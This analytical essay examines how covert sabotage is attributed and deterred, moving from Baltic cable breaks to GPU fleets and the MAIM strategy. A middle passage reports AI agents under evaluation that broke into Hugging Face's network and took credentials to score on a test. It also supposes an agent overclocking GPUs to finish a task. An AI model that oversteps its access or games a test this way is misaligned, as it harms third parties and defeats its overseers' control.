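The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that submarine cables suffer about 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of them. The Baltic is shallow and full of ships, so some cable breaks there are to be expected. Since 2023, however, several have involved ships travelling to or from Russian ports, while Russia was at war with Ukraine and hostile to most of the countries around the Baltic.

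In October 2023 a ship's anchor damaged the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and two telecoms cables broke at around the same time. Finnish police recovered an anchor near the pipeline and linked it to the *Newnew Polar Bear*, a Hong Kong-flagged container ship. In 2024 China acknowledged that the ship had caused the damage but called it an accident in a storm. Estonia's defence minister publicly doubted that explanation. Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain with criminal damage in 2025.

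In November 2024 two more telecoms cables broke within about a day, one between Lithuania and Sweden and the other between Finland and Germany. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said almost immediately that nobody believed the breaks were accidental. Suspicion fell on the Chinese bulk carrier *Yi Peng 3*, which had passed over both cables. China led the inspection on board, and Swedish and other European officials observed. In April 2025 the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority said it could not determine whether the crew had dropped the anchor deliberately or failed to secure it.

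On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across the Estlink 2 power cable and four telecoms cables between Finland and its neighbours. Finnish authorities boarded the ship and took it into Finnish waters, so they had far better access to the evidence than Sweden had with the *Yi Peng 3*. Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who denied wrongdoing. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court ruled that Finland lacked jurisdiction because the damage had occurred outside its territorial waters. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the crew had acted deliberately, and the prosecutors appealed.

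The case of the cargo ship *Vezhen* ended much faster. Sweden seized the ship after a cable between Latvia and Sweden broke on 26 January 2025. Eight days later the Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. On 31 December 2025, a cable between Helsinki and Tallinn broke in another case of suspected anchor damage, and Finland seized the cargo ship *Fitburg*.

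Officials disagreed about the pattern as well as the individual ships. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that American and European security officials increasingly thought the breaks were accidents, caused by inexperienced crews on badly maintained ships. That would also explain why the number rose, because sanctions had pushed Russian oil onto a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with unclear ownership, and more badly maintained ships should mean more dragged anchors. Faults in a GPU fleet can likewise increase without sabotage when the GPUs reach the age at which they start to fail.

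Counting broken cables overstates the evidence of sabotage, because one anchor can break several. The *Eagle S* damaged five cables in one event. Counting by ship gives three events in the ten weeks from mid-November 2024.

Whether three such events in ten weeks is suspicious depends on how often they normally happen in the Baltic, which the worldwide figure doesn't show. If the Baltic normally had two a year, the chance of three or more in a given ten-week period would be about 0.7%. If it normally had five a year, the chance would be about 7%. Both figures make sabotage look more likely than they should, because people chose those ten weeks after noticing the cluster.

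In these cases, engineers knew within hours that a cable had broken and roughly where, and they soon had a suspect ship from tracking data. Intent was harder to establish, because a careless crew and a crew following orders can leave the same cable damage and drag mark on the seabed. Evidence that could distinguish an accident from sabotage, such as messages, orders or the condition of the anchor's locks, is on the ship or in another country.

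### How the cases differ from a GPU fleet

| Case | Number of devices | Records | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 8,700 centrifuges | Inspection figures every few months for outsiders, and internal logs for Iran | Iran had the machines, and outside researchers had the code |
| Fast16 | Unknown | No published results from a victim | Security firms have the code, and any victim would have the simulation results |
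| Baltic cables | Several hundred cable systems worldwide | Good records of breaks and ships' movements, poor records of what crews did | Cable owners, coastal states, shipowners and the ship's flag state |
| GPU fleet | Tens of thousands of GPUs or more | Potentially a log of every detected error | The operator has the GPUs and logs, and the vendor has the design |

A GPU operator starts with better information than most of these investigators had. Albright and colleagues had to infer the state of thousands of centrifuges from inspections on a few dates, whereas an operator can record when each GPU failed and on which calculation. The operator also owns the suspect GPU and can examine it without a government's permission, though it may need the vendor's help to understand what it finds.

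Stuxnet and Fast16 may make hidden sabotage look easier to discover than it is. Both were software, and outsiders obtained copies because Stuxnet spread too far and somebody uploaded Fast16. An altered circuit can't spread to other computers, so a state's tampering with chips could remain undiscovered for much longer, and until it was found it would be missing from the public cases.

Ordinary GPU faults would hide sabotage less well than routine centrifuge failures did at Natanz. At ByteDance's rate, about 0.3% of GPUs become detectably faulty in a year, compared with up to 10% of the centrifuges at Natanz. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would therefore have about 80 newly faulty ones in 90 days. Losing 1,000 machines in that time was about five times the normal rate at Natanz, but would be more than 12 times the normal rate in the GPU fleet.

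## Naming a culprit and deciding whether to accuse

Whether something was sabotage and who did it are separate questions. Researchers know that Fast16 is a sabotage tool but not who made it. In the case of the *Eagle S*, Finland knew that the ship had broken the cables but not whether its crew meant to.

A victim who accuses a foreign government of sabotaging its GPUs is making three judgements:

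1. Somebody damaged the GPUs on purpose.
2. A particular person or organisation did it.
3. A government ordered it.

### How confidence shrinks along the chain

Suppose suspicion falls on a maintenance contractor with links to a foreign government. Analysts think there is an 80% chance that the damage was deliberate. If it was, they think there is a 70% chance that the contractor did it, and if the contractor did it, an 80% chance that the government gave the order. The probability that all three are true is:

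0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45

The analysts consider each step likely, but the full accusation is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

| What happened | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate damage | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| Sabotage by somebody else | 0.8 × 0.3 | 24% |
| Sabotage by the contractor, without a government order | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 11% |
| Sabotage by the contractor, on a government's orders | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 45% |

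Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps are true. One piece of evidence can support several steps. If an intelligence agency intercepted a message in which an official told the contractor to damage the GPUs, all three probabilities would rise. If each rose to 95%, their product would be about 86%.

### How intelligence agencies express doubt

American intelligence analysts have to follow rules on expressing uncertainty, set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives seven ranges of probability and the words for each:

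| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The contractor case comes to 44.8% before rounding, which is on the border between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". An official who heard "likely" at each of the three steps might expect a higher figure.

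Analysts also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, separately from how probable they think the judgement is. They might write that a government probably ordered the sabotage, then add in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this because it depends on one informant. ODNI forbids combining the two in one sentence because readers confuse them. But the rules never defined the confidence levels, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University. Most agencies use high, moderate and low, but they disagree on the criteria, so "moderate confidence" may mean different things at two agencies.

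The standards also require analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations. For a GPU fleet, those would include ordinary faults and every other party with access to the hardware.

### Attribution as a process

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution is a gradual process of reducing uncertainty, not a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The process has three levels. Technical work establishes how the attack happened. Operational work establishes what kind of attack it was and what the attacker needed to know and own. Strategic work deals with who was responsible and why.

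Uncertainty tends to grow as the questions move from technical to strategic. An engineer can test whether firmware changes a calculation, but testing the firmware will not show why a government wanted the change.

Analysis at the operational level can rule out many suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the Natanz plant and probably IR-1 centrifuges to test their code on, and few governments could have obtained these. The need for test hardware would rule out fewer suspects in a GPU case, because many companies and states can buy or rent the same model of GPU. An altered circuit would narrow the list far more than altered firmware, because changing a circuit requires access to the chip's design or manufacture.

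Rid and Buchanan also stress aperture, intelligence officers' term for the range of sources an investigation can draw on. Their main example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government and university networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They used all of this evidence to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

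Their account concerns network intrusions, which usually leave more evidence of who was responsible than a tampered chip would. They also warn that mathematical models of attribution can make it look more precise than the evidence supports. That warning applies to the contractor example, because the 80% and 70% are human judgements, and multiplying them only shows what they imply together.

### Why the proof usually lies outside the chip

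If a laboratory found an altered circuit, it would have strong evidence of sabotage but probably would not know who was responsible. Most evidence identifying the culprit would have to come from elsewhere.

Access records are the easiest place to start. They can show which account changed a GPU's settings and when, but not necessarily who was using the account. If it belongs to a technician who was on holiday that day, somebody may have stolen the password. Door records, staff rotas and camera footage can help to check who was there.

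Recovered code can link one operation to another. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet also wrote Duqu, a spying program, because the two programs shared key modules that were not widely available. Tools that many attackers use are much weaker evidence. Attackers can easily fake their working hours and the language in their code, as Rid and Buchanan note, but investigators still use both to support other evidence.

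AI may be making it easier to imitate other attackers. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, several of whom work for a security company, had AI agents copy five known state hacking groups. They argue that investigators could mistake the agents for the real groups. AI might also help investigators sift more evidence, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open which effect will be larger.

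Supply-chain tracing narrows down where the tampering happened. If a GPU's firmware matched the manufacturer's reference when it left the factory but not when it reached the data centre, somebody probably changed it in between. Investigators can then list who handled the delivery. The method depends on trustworthy factory records, and a record created only after the problem appeared is much weaker evidence.

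Human sources and intercepted communications are often the only evidence of an order. Identifying one person can also lead to an organisation. Rid and Buchanan describe how the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's online name to a real person, then used photographs from that person's online album to find the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. But a private company can't normally intercept a government's telephone calls, so states usually have the best evidence for the third judgement.

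States have a fairly good record of attributing network attacks. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, a paper from ETH Zürich, observes that they have attributed much of the significant activity. Gekker and colleagues think the United States usually identifies the source of a major operation but finds it harder to prove this publicly. Neither assessment includes attacks that nobody noticed, and no comparable record exists for covertly altered GPUs.

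### Who else could have done it

An insider may be the most obvious alternative to a foreign state. Rid and Buchanan report that insiders were the most common cause of the few known cases of successful sabotage against industrial control systems. The sample is small and more than a decade old, but the pattern is easy to explain, since employees already have access and know how the equipment works. An insider with a grievance could damage GPUs without foreign help.

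Insiders can also work for a state. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Although neither case involved damaged GPUs, they show why finding the technician who changed the firmware leaves the third judgement open. Investigators would still need evidence of payments, instructions or contacts, which a foreign passport does not provide.

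Criminals usually want money, and silent corruption is a poor way to get it. A blackmailer would have to tell the victim about the damage at some point, and would normally find it easier to lock the victim's files. Fraud is more plausible. A dealer who sold worn GPUs as new, with false paperwork, could cause a cluster of early failures in one delivery. The investigator would then find real deception, even though the dealer never intended to harm a training run.

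A supplier hiding a defect could leave similarly confusing evidence. If a manufacturer discovered that some of its GPUs made errors and released firmware that suppressed the warnings instead of fixing the errors, the operator would find undisclosed, deliberately written code that made wrong results harder to notice. The manufacturer's aim, though, would have been to avoid the cost of a recall. Finding the same code on GPUs sold to companies in many countries, including the suspected state, would suggest a commercial motive. Code that became active in only one customer's fleet would be harder to explain that way.

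AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also exceed their authority. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as driven by AI from start to finish. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company did not yet know which model had powered the agents.

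On 21 July OpenAI (2026) linked the incident to an evaluation of its own models. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to help them pass a test, and OpenAI said they had no malicious intent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. These descriptions are compatible because an agent can pursue a high score in ways its developer never wanted.

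The incident involved unauthorised access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, not hardware sabotage, and the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. An analyst who saw a skilled, persistent intrusion in mid-July and considered only states and criminals would have missed the real cause. An agent that manages a GPU fleet could conceivably raise clock speeds to finish a job sooner and cause calculation errors. Investigators should therefore check what the operator's own agents did, and ask other developers about theirs, before attributing unexplained changes to a foreign intelligence service.

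Such a case also complicates the first judgement, because an agent might change a setting on purpose, in the sense that the change served its task, although no person wanted the damage. A government could still be responsible if it had released the agent or ignored warnings about it, but accusing a government of losing control of an agent is different from accusing it of ordering the damage.

### The threshold for accusing

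The probability needed for an accusation depends on what the victim would gain or lose by making it. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true. Let B be the gain from a correct accusation and C the cost of a false one, both compared with saying nothing. The expected value of accusing is:

*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C

The victim should accuse if this is greater than zero. Moving the second term to the other side gives *p* × B > (1 − *p*) × C. Adding *p* × C to both sides gives *p* × (B + C) > C, and so:

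*p* > C ÷ (B + C)

The gain might include help from allies, compensation, or an end to the attacks. The harm might include a diplomatic crisis and less trust in the victim's next accusation. Nobody can measure these exactly, so the values here are only illustrative.

The first option is a private protest, in which diplomats raise the matter confidentially. If B is 3 and C is 2, the threshold is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The contractor case, at 45%, exceeds it.

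A public accusation probably brings a larger benefit if it is right (B) and does more harm if it is wrong (C). If B is 10 and C is 40, the threshold is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. At 45%, the expected value is 4.5 − 22, or −17.5, so a public accusation would be a serious mistake.

The probability has to match the exact claim. The same victim could announce with 80% confidence that somebody had sabotaged its GPUs, with 56% confidence that the contractor did it, or with 45% confidence that the government was responsible. A government that has good evidence of sabotage but weak evidence of who did it can truthfully say so.

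A victim whose suspicion passes the threshold may still do better to wait. At 85%, accusing publicly right away has an expected value of 8.5 − 6, or 2.5. If a few more months of investigation would settle the question, the victim could accuse only if the suspicion proved correct, which would be worth 0.85 × 10, or 8.5. Even if the delay halved the gain, waiting would be worth 4.25. The advantage of waiting shrinks if the investigation is unlikely to settle the question, or if the sabotage continues in the meantime.

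Rid and Buchanan would probably distrust this calculation, since they argue that political stakes determine how much effort a government puts into attribution and when it considers the result good enough. The formula can help explain a disagreement, though it doesn't replace that decision. Two ministers who both think the probability is 70% may disagree only because one expects a false accusation to cause a much worse crisis.

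### Comparing the responses

The table also covers quiet repair and retaliation, with all values on the same illustrative scale. The last column gives the probability each of the three judgements would need if all three were equally likely.

| Response | B | C | Probability needed | Needed for each judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet repair | 2 | 0.2 | 9%, for sabotage by anyone | Only the first applies |
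| Private protest to a government | 3 | 2 | 40% | 74% |
| Public accusation of a government | 10 | 40 | 80% | 93% |
| Retaliation against a government | 15 | 285 | 95% | 98% |

Quiet repair means replacing the suspect hardware, closing off the likely route of attack and saying nothing publicly. It makes sense even when sabotage is unlikely, because new passwords and clean firmware are useful whoever was responsible. It also lets the investigation continue, as long as engineers preserve the evidence before making repairs. However, other operators with the same problem get no warning.

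A private protest gives the accused government a chance to stop, or to investigate a contractor it doesn't control, without public embarrassment. The government can also deny everything. A mistaken accusation does less damage in private because few people know about it, but a guilty government will learn from the protest that the victim has noticed.

Public accusation puts more pressure on the attacker and can improve the evidence, because outside experts join the investigation. After Stuxnet's code became public, companies and research institutes worked out much of how it functioned. Exposure can also interrupt an operation. Rid and Buchanan report that the operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, shut it down within an hour of a public report. APT1, a Chinese group, stopped the exposed activity for 41 days and did not return to its normal level until nearly 160 days after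 the report that exposed it.

Spies can switch off their servers, but a circuit altered by sabotage stays in the GPU until somebody removes it.

The victim can also publish the attack method without naming anyone. Two other spying operations, Miniduke and Icefog, disappeared after the security company Kaspersky described them, even though it did not name even a suspected country. For GPUs, a technical warning could help other operators find bad firmware while avoiding most of the harm of a false accusation.

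Retaliation needs the strongest evidence because it can't be undone. An apology can repair some of the harm from a false accusation, but not the harm from a cyberattack or physical strike on an innocent country. Sanctions fall between accusation and attack because a government can lift them, but the affected companies may not recover their losses.

Each threshold marks the point above which a response is better than doing nothing, but another response may be better still. With these values, public accusation is better than doing nothing above 80%, but better than a private protest only above about 84%. Retaliation is better than public accusation only above 98%.

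### Who controls the evidence

The operator holds the GPUs, the logs and the model, so a government may have to rely on a company with its own interest in whether the cause is found to be sabotage. A lab whose model is late might rather blame a foreign enemy than its own engineers, especially if a claim of sabotage would bring sympathy or public money. Another lab might hide real sabotage for fear that customers would lose trust in its models.

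A company can influence an outside review by setting its scope. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The choice was defensible because many of the key events happened that week, and the reviewers published 91 pages of analysis. But they could not independently check what happened before or after. In a case of slow GPU damage, a one-week window might exclude both the original tampering and most of its effects.

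Suppliers worry about liability. A manufacturer may have to replace defective GPUs, whereas tampering after delivery is somebody else's fault. Tampering inside its own factory might be the worst finding for the manufacturer. Suppose it says that no other customer has reported the same error. If it would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Other customers' records would be much better evidence, but those customers may not want to share them.

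Gekker and colleagues say legal, reputational and competitive risks hinder the sharing of information about AI incidents, and suggest liability protection for companies that report in good faith. Such protection would make companies more willing to report, but it wouldn't stop them from blaming the wrong party. Investigators could reduce that risk by having an outside body store copies of the logs from the start and choose which period to examine.

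A government's biases can also lead it to blame the wrong party. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators finding that local Shia activists were behind a 2012 attack on the state oil company. The investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence did not fully support this. A government that already expects sabotage from a rival could likewise assume that the rival's foreign ministry directed an insider. A second team that starts with a different suspect might catch the mistake.

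Secrecy makes this harder to correct, because publishing intelligence can reveal how an agency obtained it. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the attack on the Saudi company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without giving evidence of a link. Two years later the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and named the victims and the stolen data. Rid and Buchanan think the extra detail made the second accusation more credible, although it included little of the underlying proof.

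If a GPU were sabotaged, the evidence that the victim could safely publish would mostly support the first judgement, because other countries could repeat the tests on the GPU and its firmware. The evidence for the other two might come from an informant or an intercepted call, and the victim could lose that source by revealing it. A government could therefore convince other countries that somebody had sabotaged its GPUs, but still have to ask them to trust its claim about who did it.

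## What uncertain attribution does to deterrence by sabotage

A government that can't prove who damaged its GPUs will struggle to accuse anyone. But the uncertainty also weakens deterrence, because a rival that blames faulty chips has no reason to change course. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage but includes covert sabotage among its methods.

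### MAIM and its covert step

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what could happen if one state built superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before its rivals did. That state could use the AI to dominate the others, or lose control of it and put them all in danger. The paper predicts that rivals will disable such a project before it gets that far, and that a state that foresees this will hold back.

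The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on cooling or power, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. In covert sabotage, insiders or hackers quietly degrade training so that the finished model is "lackluster". The paper's example ladder includes cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps hide many cyberattacks and limits the diplomatic fallout.

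They also write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. This is hard to combine with covert sabotage. A state can make its willingness to sabotage AI projects known and still hide each operation, but a target that never learns of an operation can't interpret it correctly.

### Delay and deterrence

Sabotage meant to cause delay works best when nobody notices it. If engineers blame worn GPUs for a spoiled run, they replace them and go back to a checkpoint, and the saboteur can strike again. Delay is also the more realistic aim, since silent errors did little lasting harm to models in experiments.

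Deterrence requires the target to notice. Its leaders have to recognise that the failures are deliberate and believe that they would end if the project did. A rough formula for the effect on their decision is:

pressure to stop = (chance of losses if the project continues − chance of losses if it stops) × size of the losses

Both probabilities are the leaders' own estimates. Suppose the losses would be 100 units, and the leaders expect them with a probability of 60% if they continue and 10% if they stop. The pressure to stop is (0.6 − 0.1) × 100, or 50 units. If they blame worn chips instead, they expect the same 60% whatever the GPUs are working on, so the pressure is zero even though the damage is just as bad.

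The saboteur could privately claim responsibility. That would turn the damage into a threat, but it would also prompt the target's engineers to look for tampering. A state that had done nothing could also claim responsibility for ordinary faults, since some GPUs in a large fleet are always failing. The target could ask for a detail only the saboteur would know, but the saboteur might refuse because the detail could help engineers remove the tampering.

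### What MAIM's critics say about hidden damage

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four: an obvious red line, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. On attribution, they discuss attackers who use advanced AI to imitate another country's hackers. They don't discuss hardware that fails quietly, so extending their point to GPUs is an inference. The problem may be worse with GPUs, because the target may not realise it was attacked.

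They also argue that fear of retaliation could deter sabotage itself, and note that American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state that feared such a response would have good reason to prefer damage that looks accidental.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest to addressing hidden degradation. It argues that developers track a model's performance closely enough that they would probably notice interference before training ended. They could then go back to the last good version, so the sabotage would only delay them. This is too optimistic about detection, since watching the loss caught only 16% of the faults that ByteDance's engineers injected. But the conclusion probably still holds, because errors too small to show in the loss have mostly been too small to ruin a model.

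MIRI adds that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that an operator under attack could simply turn off the power. The second point applies better to a sudden attack on the hardware than to a slow one, which gives nobody a reason to turn anything off. The essay also lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is a credible ability to carry out the threat, which a state can't demonstrate with sabotage that is mistaken for wear.

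In two tabletop exercises that the essay mentions, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly. A few games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with covert sabotage causing delay without deterring anyone.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, worries that states may not be able to tell how far their rivals have got. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage it. Arnold doesn't discuss faulty hardware, but hidden sabotage would probably make this problem worse. If a rival's model came out late, the saboteur couldn't easily tell whether its own operation, ordinary faults or a poor design had caused the delay, so it wouldn't know whether to do more.

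Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". States would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded, not in revenge for an attack, and the risk of disruption could discourage the project whoever was behind it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the target needn't know which rival acted. If three states have all warned against the same project, stopping it would satisfy all three. But the target still needs to know that somebody acted. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this when they write that early escalations can "act as a message that a line has been crossed". A few more faulty GPUs than usual would not convey that message unless a warning came with them.

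A publicly known threat could still have some effect before anyone carries it out. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state racing ahead would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. But some protection against silent corruption adds little overhead. ByteDance's monitoring, for example, slowed training by less than 1%.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* questions whether states could keep sabotaging each other, since each side would strengthen its defences and might run out of methods. Hidden sabotage would probably remain usable for longer because the target learns less from it. This gives a saboteur another reason to keep the sabotage secret, and so to settle for delaying the target rather than deterring it.

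### A model of deterrence with uncertain blame

MAIM uses sabotage to deter an AI project. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) provides a mathematical model that helps answer the separate question of whether a victim can deter the sabotage. The paper was written with cyberattacks in mind, so applying its model to GPU faults is an inference.

The model has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal, which may look normal or may point to an attack, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

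An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* from retaliating against the guilty party, but loses 1 − *y* if that party is innocent. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile when:

probability that the suspect is guilty > 1 − *y*

If *y* is 0.25, the defender needs to be more than 75% sure. The attacker, in turn, goes ahead when:

*x* > chance of retaliation after attacking − chance of retaliation after doing nothing

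Only the difference counts. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has nothing to lose by attacking.

Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes. A false alarm is a signal of an attack that never happened. A detection failure occurs when an attack looks like normal operation, and they cite Stuxnet as an example. Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker.

The model's main result is that suspicion of one state can embolden another. Suppose States A and B attack equally often, and the defender sees a signal that fits both equally well. Each is then 50% likely to be guilty. If A starts to attack three times as often, the same signal means that A is 75% likely to be guilty and B only 25%. B now runs less risk of retaliation, so it attacks more often too. American authorities say that Russia used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics,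 apparently to take advantage of existing suspicion of North Korea.

A government that expects all tampering with its chips to come from one rival therefore makes tampering safer for the others.

### A fleet where faults cause false alarms

Ordinary faults weaken deterrence because they are another possible cause of an alarm, and threats can't prevent them. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, the alarm for 40 newly faulty GPUs in a month goes off in about 1% of months without sabotage and 29% of months in which somebody sabotages ten GPUs. Even if the victim retaliated after every alarm, sabotage would raise the chance of retaliation by only 28 percentage points. Any state that valued the damage at more than 0.28 times the harm it would suffer from retaliation would go ahead.

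The victim would be unwise to retaliate after every alarm, because most alarms are false if sabotage is rare. A count of 40 or more is about 29 times as probable with sabotage as without it. For an alarm to make sabotage 95% likely, or 19 to 1, the odds beforehand have to be 19 ÷ 29, or about 0.65, so sabotage would have to occur in about 39% of months.

The table shows the same calculation with the illustrative thresholds for protest, accusation and retaliation. The last column assumes that better screening has halved the number of ordinary faults, so the alarm goes off at 24.

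| Response | Probability needed | Share of months with sabotage before an alarm is enough | The same, with half the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Public accusation | 80% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Retaliation | 95% | 39% | 18% |

A saboteur who struck in one month out of five would face no retaliation if the alarm were the only evidence. In the model, the defender knows how often attackers strike, but a real government would have to guess.

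The table also assumes that only one state could be responsible. If two suspects were equally active, a count alone could not make either more than 50% likely to be guilty, so the victim could justify a private protest but never a public accusation of either.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In Baliga and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence. Detecting more attacks also improves it, as long as the defender can correctly identify who carried out the additional ones. They also find that a defender may do better to miss an attack than to detect it and suspect the wrong state.

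Other improvements can backfire. In one invented example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of the attacks. All the detected Israeli attacks look Israeli, but half of the detected Saudi attacks look Israeli and half look Saudi. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76% likely to be Israeli, so Iran retaliates.

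Now Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. This lowers the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well and deters neither country, even though it detects more attacks.

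Something similar could happen with GPUs. If laboratories got better at recognising altered circuits but not at identifying who had altered them, a government might have more proven cases of sabotage but less confidence about whom to punish for any of them.

Very precise evidence can also weaken deterrence. In another example, the United States retaliates after two-thirds of apparent North Korean attacks, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. The Americans then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. An apparent attack without the code now seems more likely to be a false alarm than it did before, so they retaliate after only a third of such cases, and North Korea's attack rate rises to a third.

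Firmware checks could have this effect on a GPU fleet. Once an operator can reliably recognise malicious firmware, a cluster of faults in GPUs with clean firmware looks less like sabotage, which benefits a saboteur who uses another method. These results depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. If attackers did not adapt, better evidence would always help.

Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender benefits from committing in advance to retaliate more strongly after some signals, but may do better to commit to retaliating less after very ambiguous ones. For a GPU operator's government, that could mean promising a strong response to physical proof of tampering but not to a high count of faulty GPUs. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that hitting back hard after every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong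 party and tempts other adversaries to attack.

### Faults mistaken for an attack

A government under threat can read too much into ordinary faults. If the government initially puts the probability that ten GPUs were sabotaged at 1 in 1,000, finding 40 newly faulty GPUs in a month instead of the expected 26.7 raises it to only 1.6%. After a year of threats between rivals, the government might start from 1 in 10, and the same count would raise the probability to 64%.

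MAIM could therefore make false alarms more dangerous, because it asks states to make their readiness to sabotage well known.

Now suppose that many of the GPUs are nearly a year old, so the operator should have expected 31.7 faults. The likelihood ratio falls from about 16 to about 3, and the probability of sabotage falls from 64% to 25%. With the earlier illustrative values, 64% would justify a private protest and 25% would not, so the decision depends on knowing how the fleet ages.

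If the government retaliated anyway, the next month's count would probably be closer to 32, because 40 was unusually high, and officials might wrongly conclude that retaliation had worked. If the count stayed high, they might think the enemy was defying them and strike harder. Worn chips would keep failing in either case. The accused state would have been attacked for sabotage it did not commit, and would have less reason to hold back in future if it expected punishment regardless.

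The United States came close to an error of this kind in 1998. Baliga and colleagues recount that it traced intrusions into its military networks to Abu Dhabi while preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### An attack mistaken for faults

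Mistaking sabotage for faults can also lead to escalation. Suppose a state sabotages ten GPUs a month as a warning and gives the rival two months to respond. The rival's monthly alarm misses the sabotage 71% of the time, so there is about a 50% chance it hasn't gone off by then (0.71 × 0.71). Even if it has, the engineers are probably looking for a bad batch of GPUs. The rival keeps training, perhaps with extra GPUs to make up for lost time.

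The saboteur thinks its rival is ignoring warnings, so it escalates to openly attacking the data centre's power supply. The rival mistook the earlier sabotage for hardware faults, so it sees this as the first attack. MIRI points out that an escalation ladder is useful partly because it gives the target a chance to back down, but a target that doesn't recognise the early steps never gets that chance.

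The delay in recognising sabotage also harms the target. Baliga and colleagues write that Iranians blamed Stuxnet's damage on faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. An AI company in the same position might redesign a sound model or dismiss good engineers. Once it learned of the sabotage, it would have to decide which checkpoints and GPUs it could still trust.

Open attacks don't have this attribution problem. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 caused obvious damage, and Iran publicly warned American companies a month later (Clancy and Naugle, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026).

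### Fault records and outside examination

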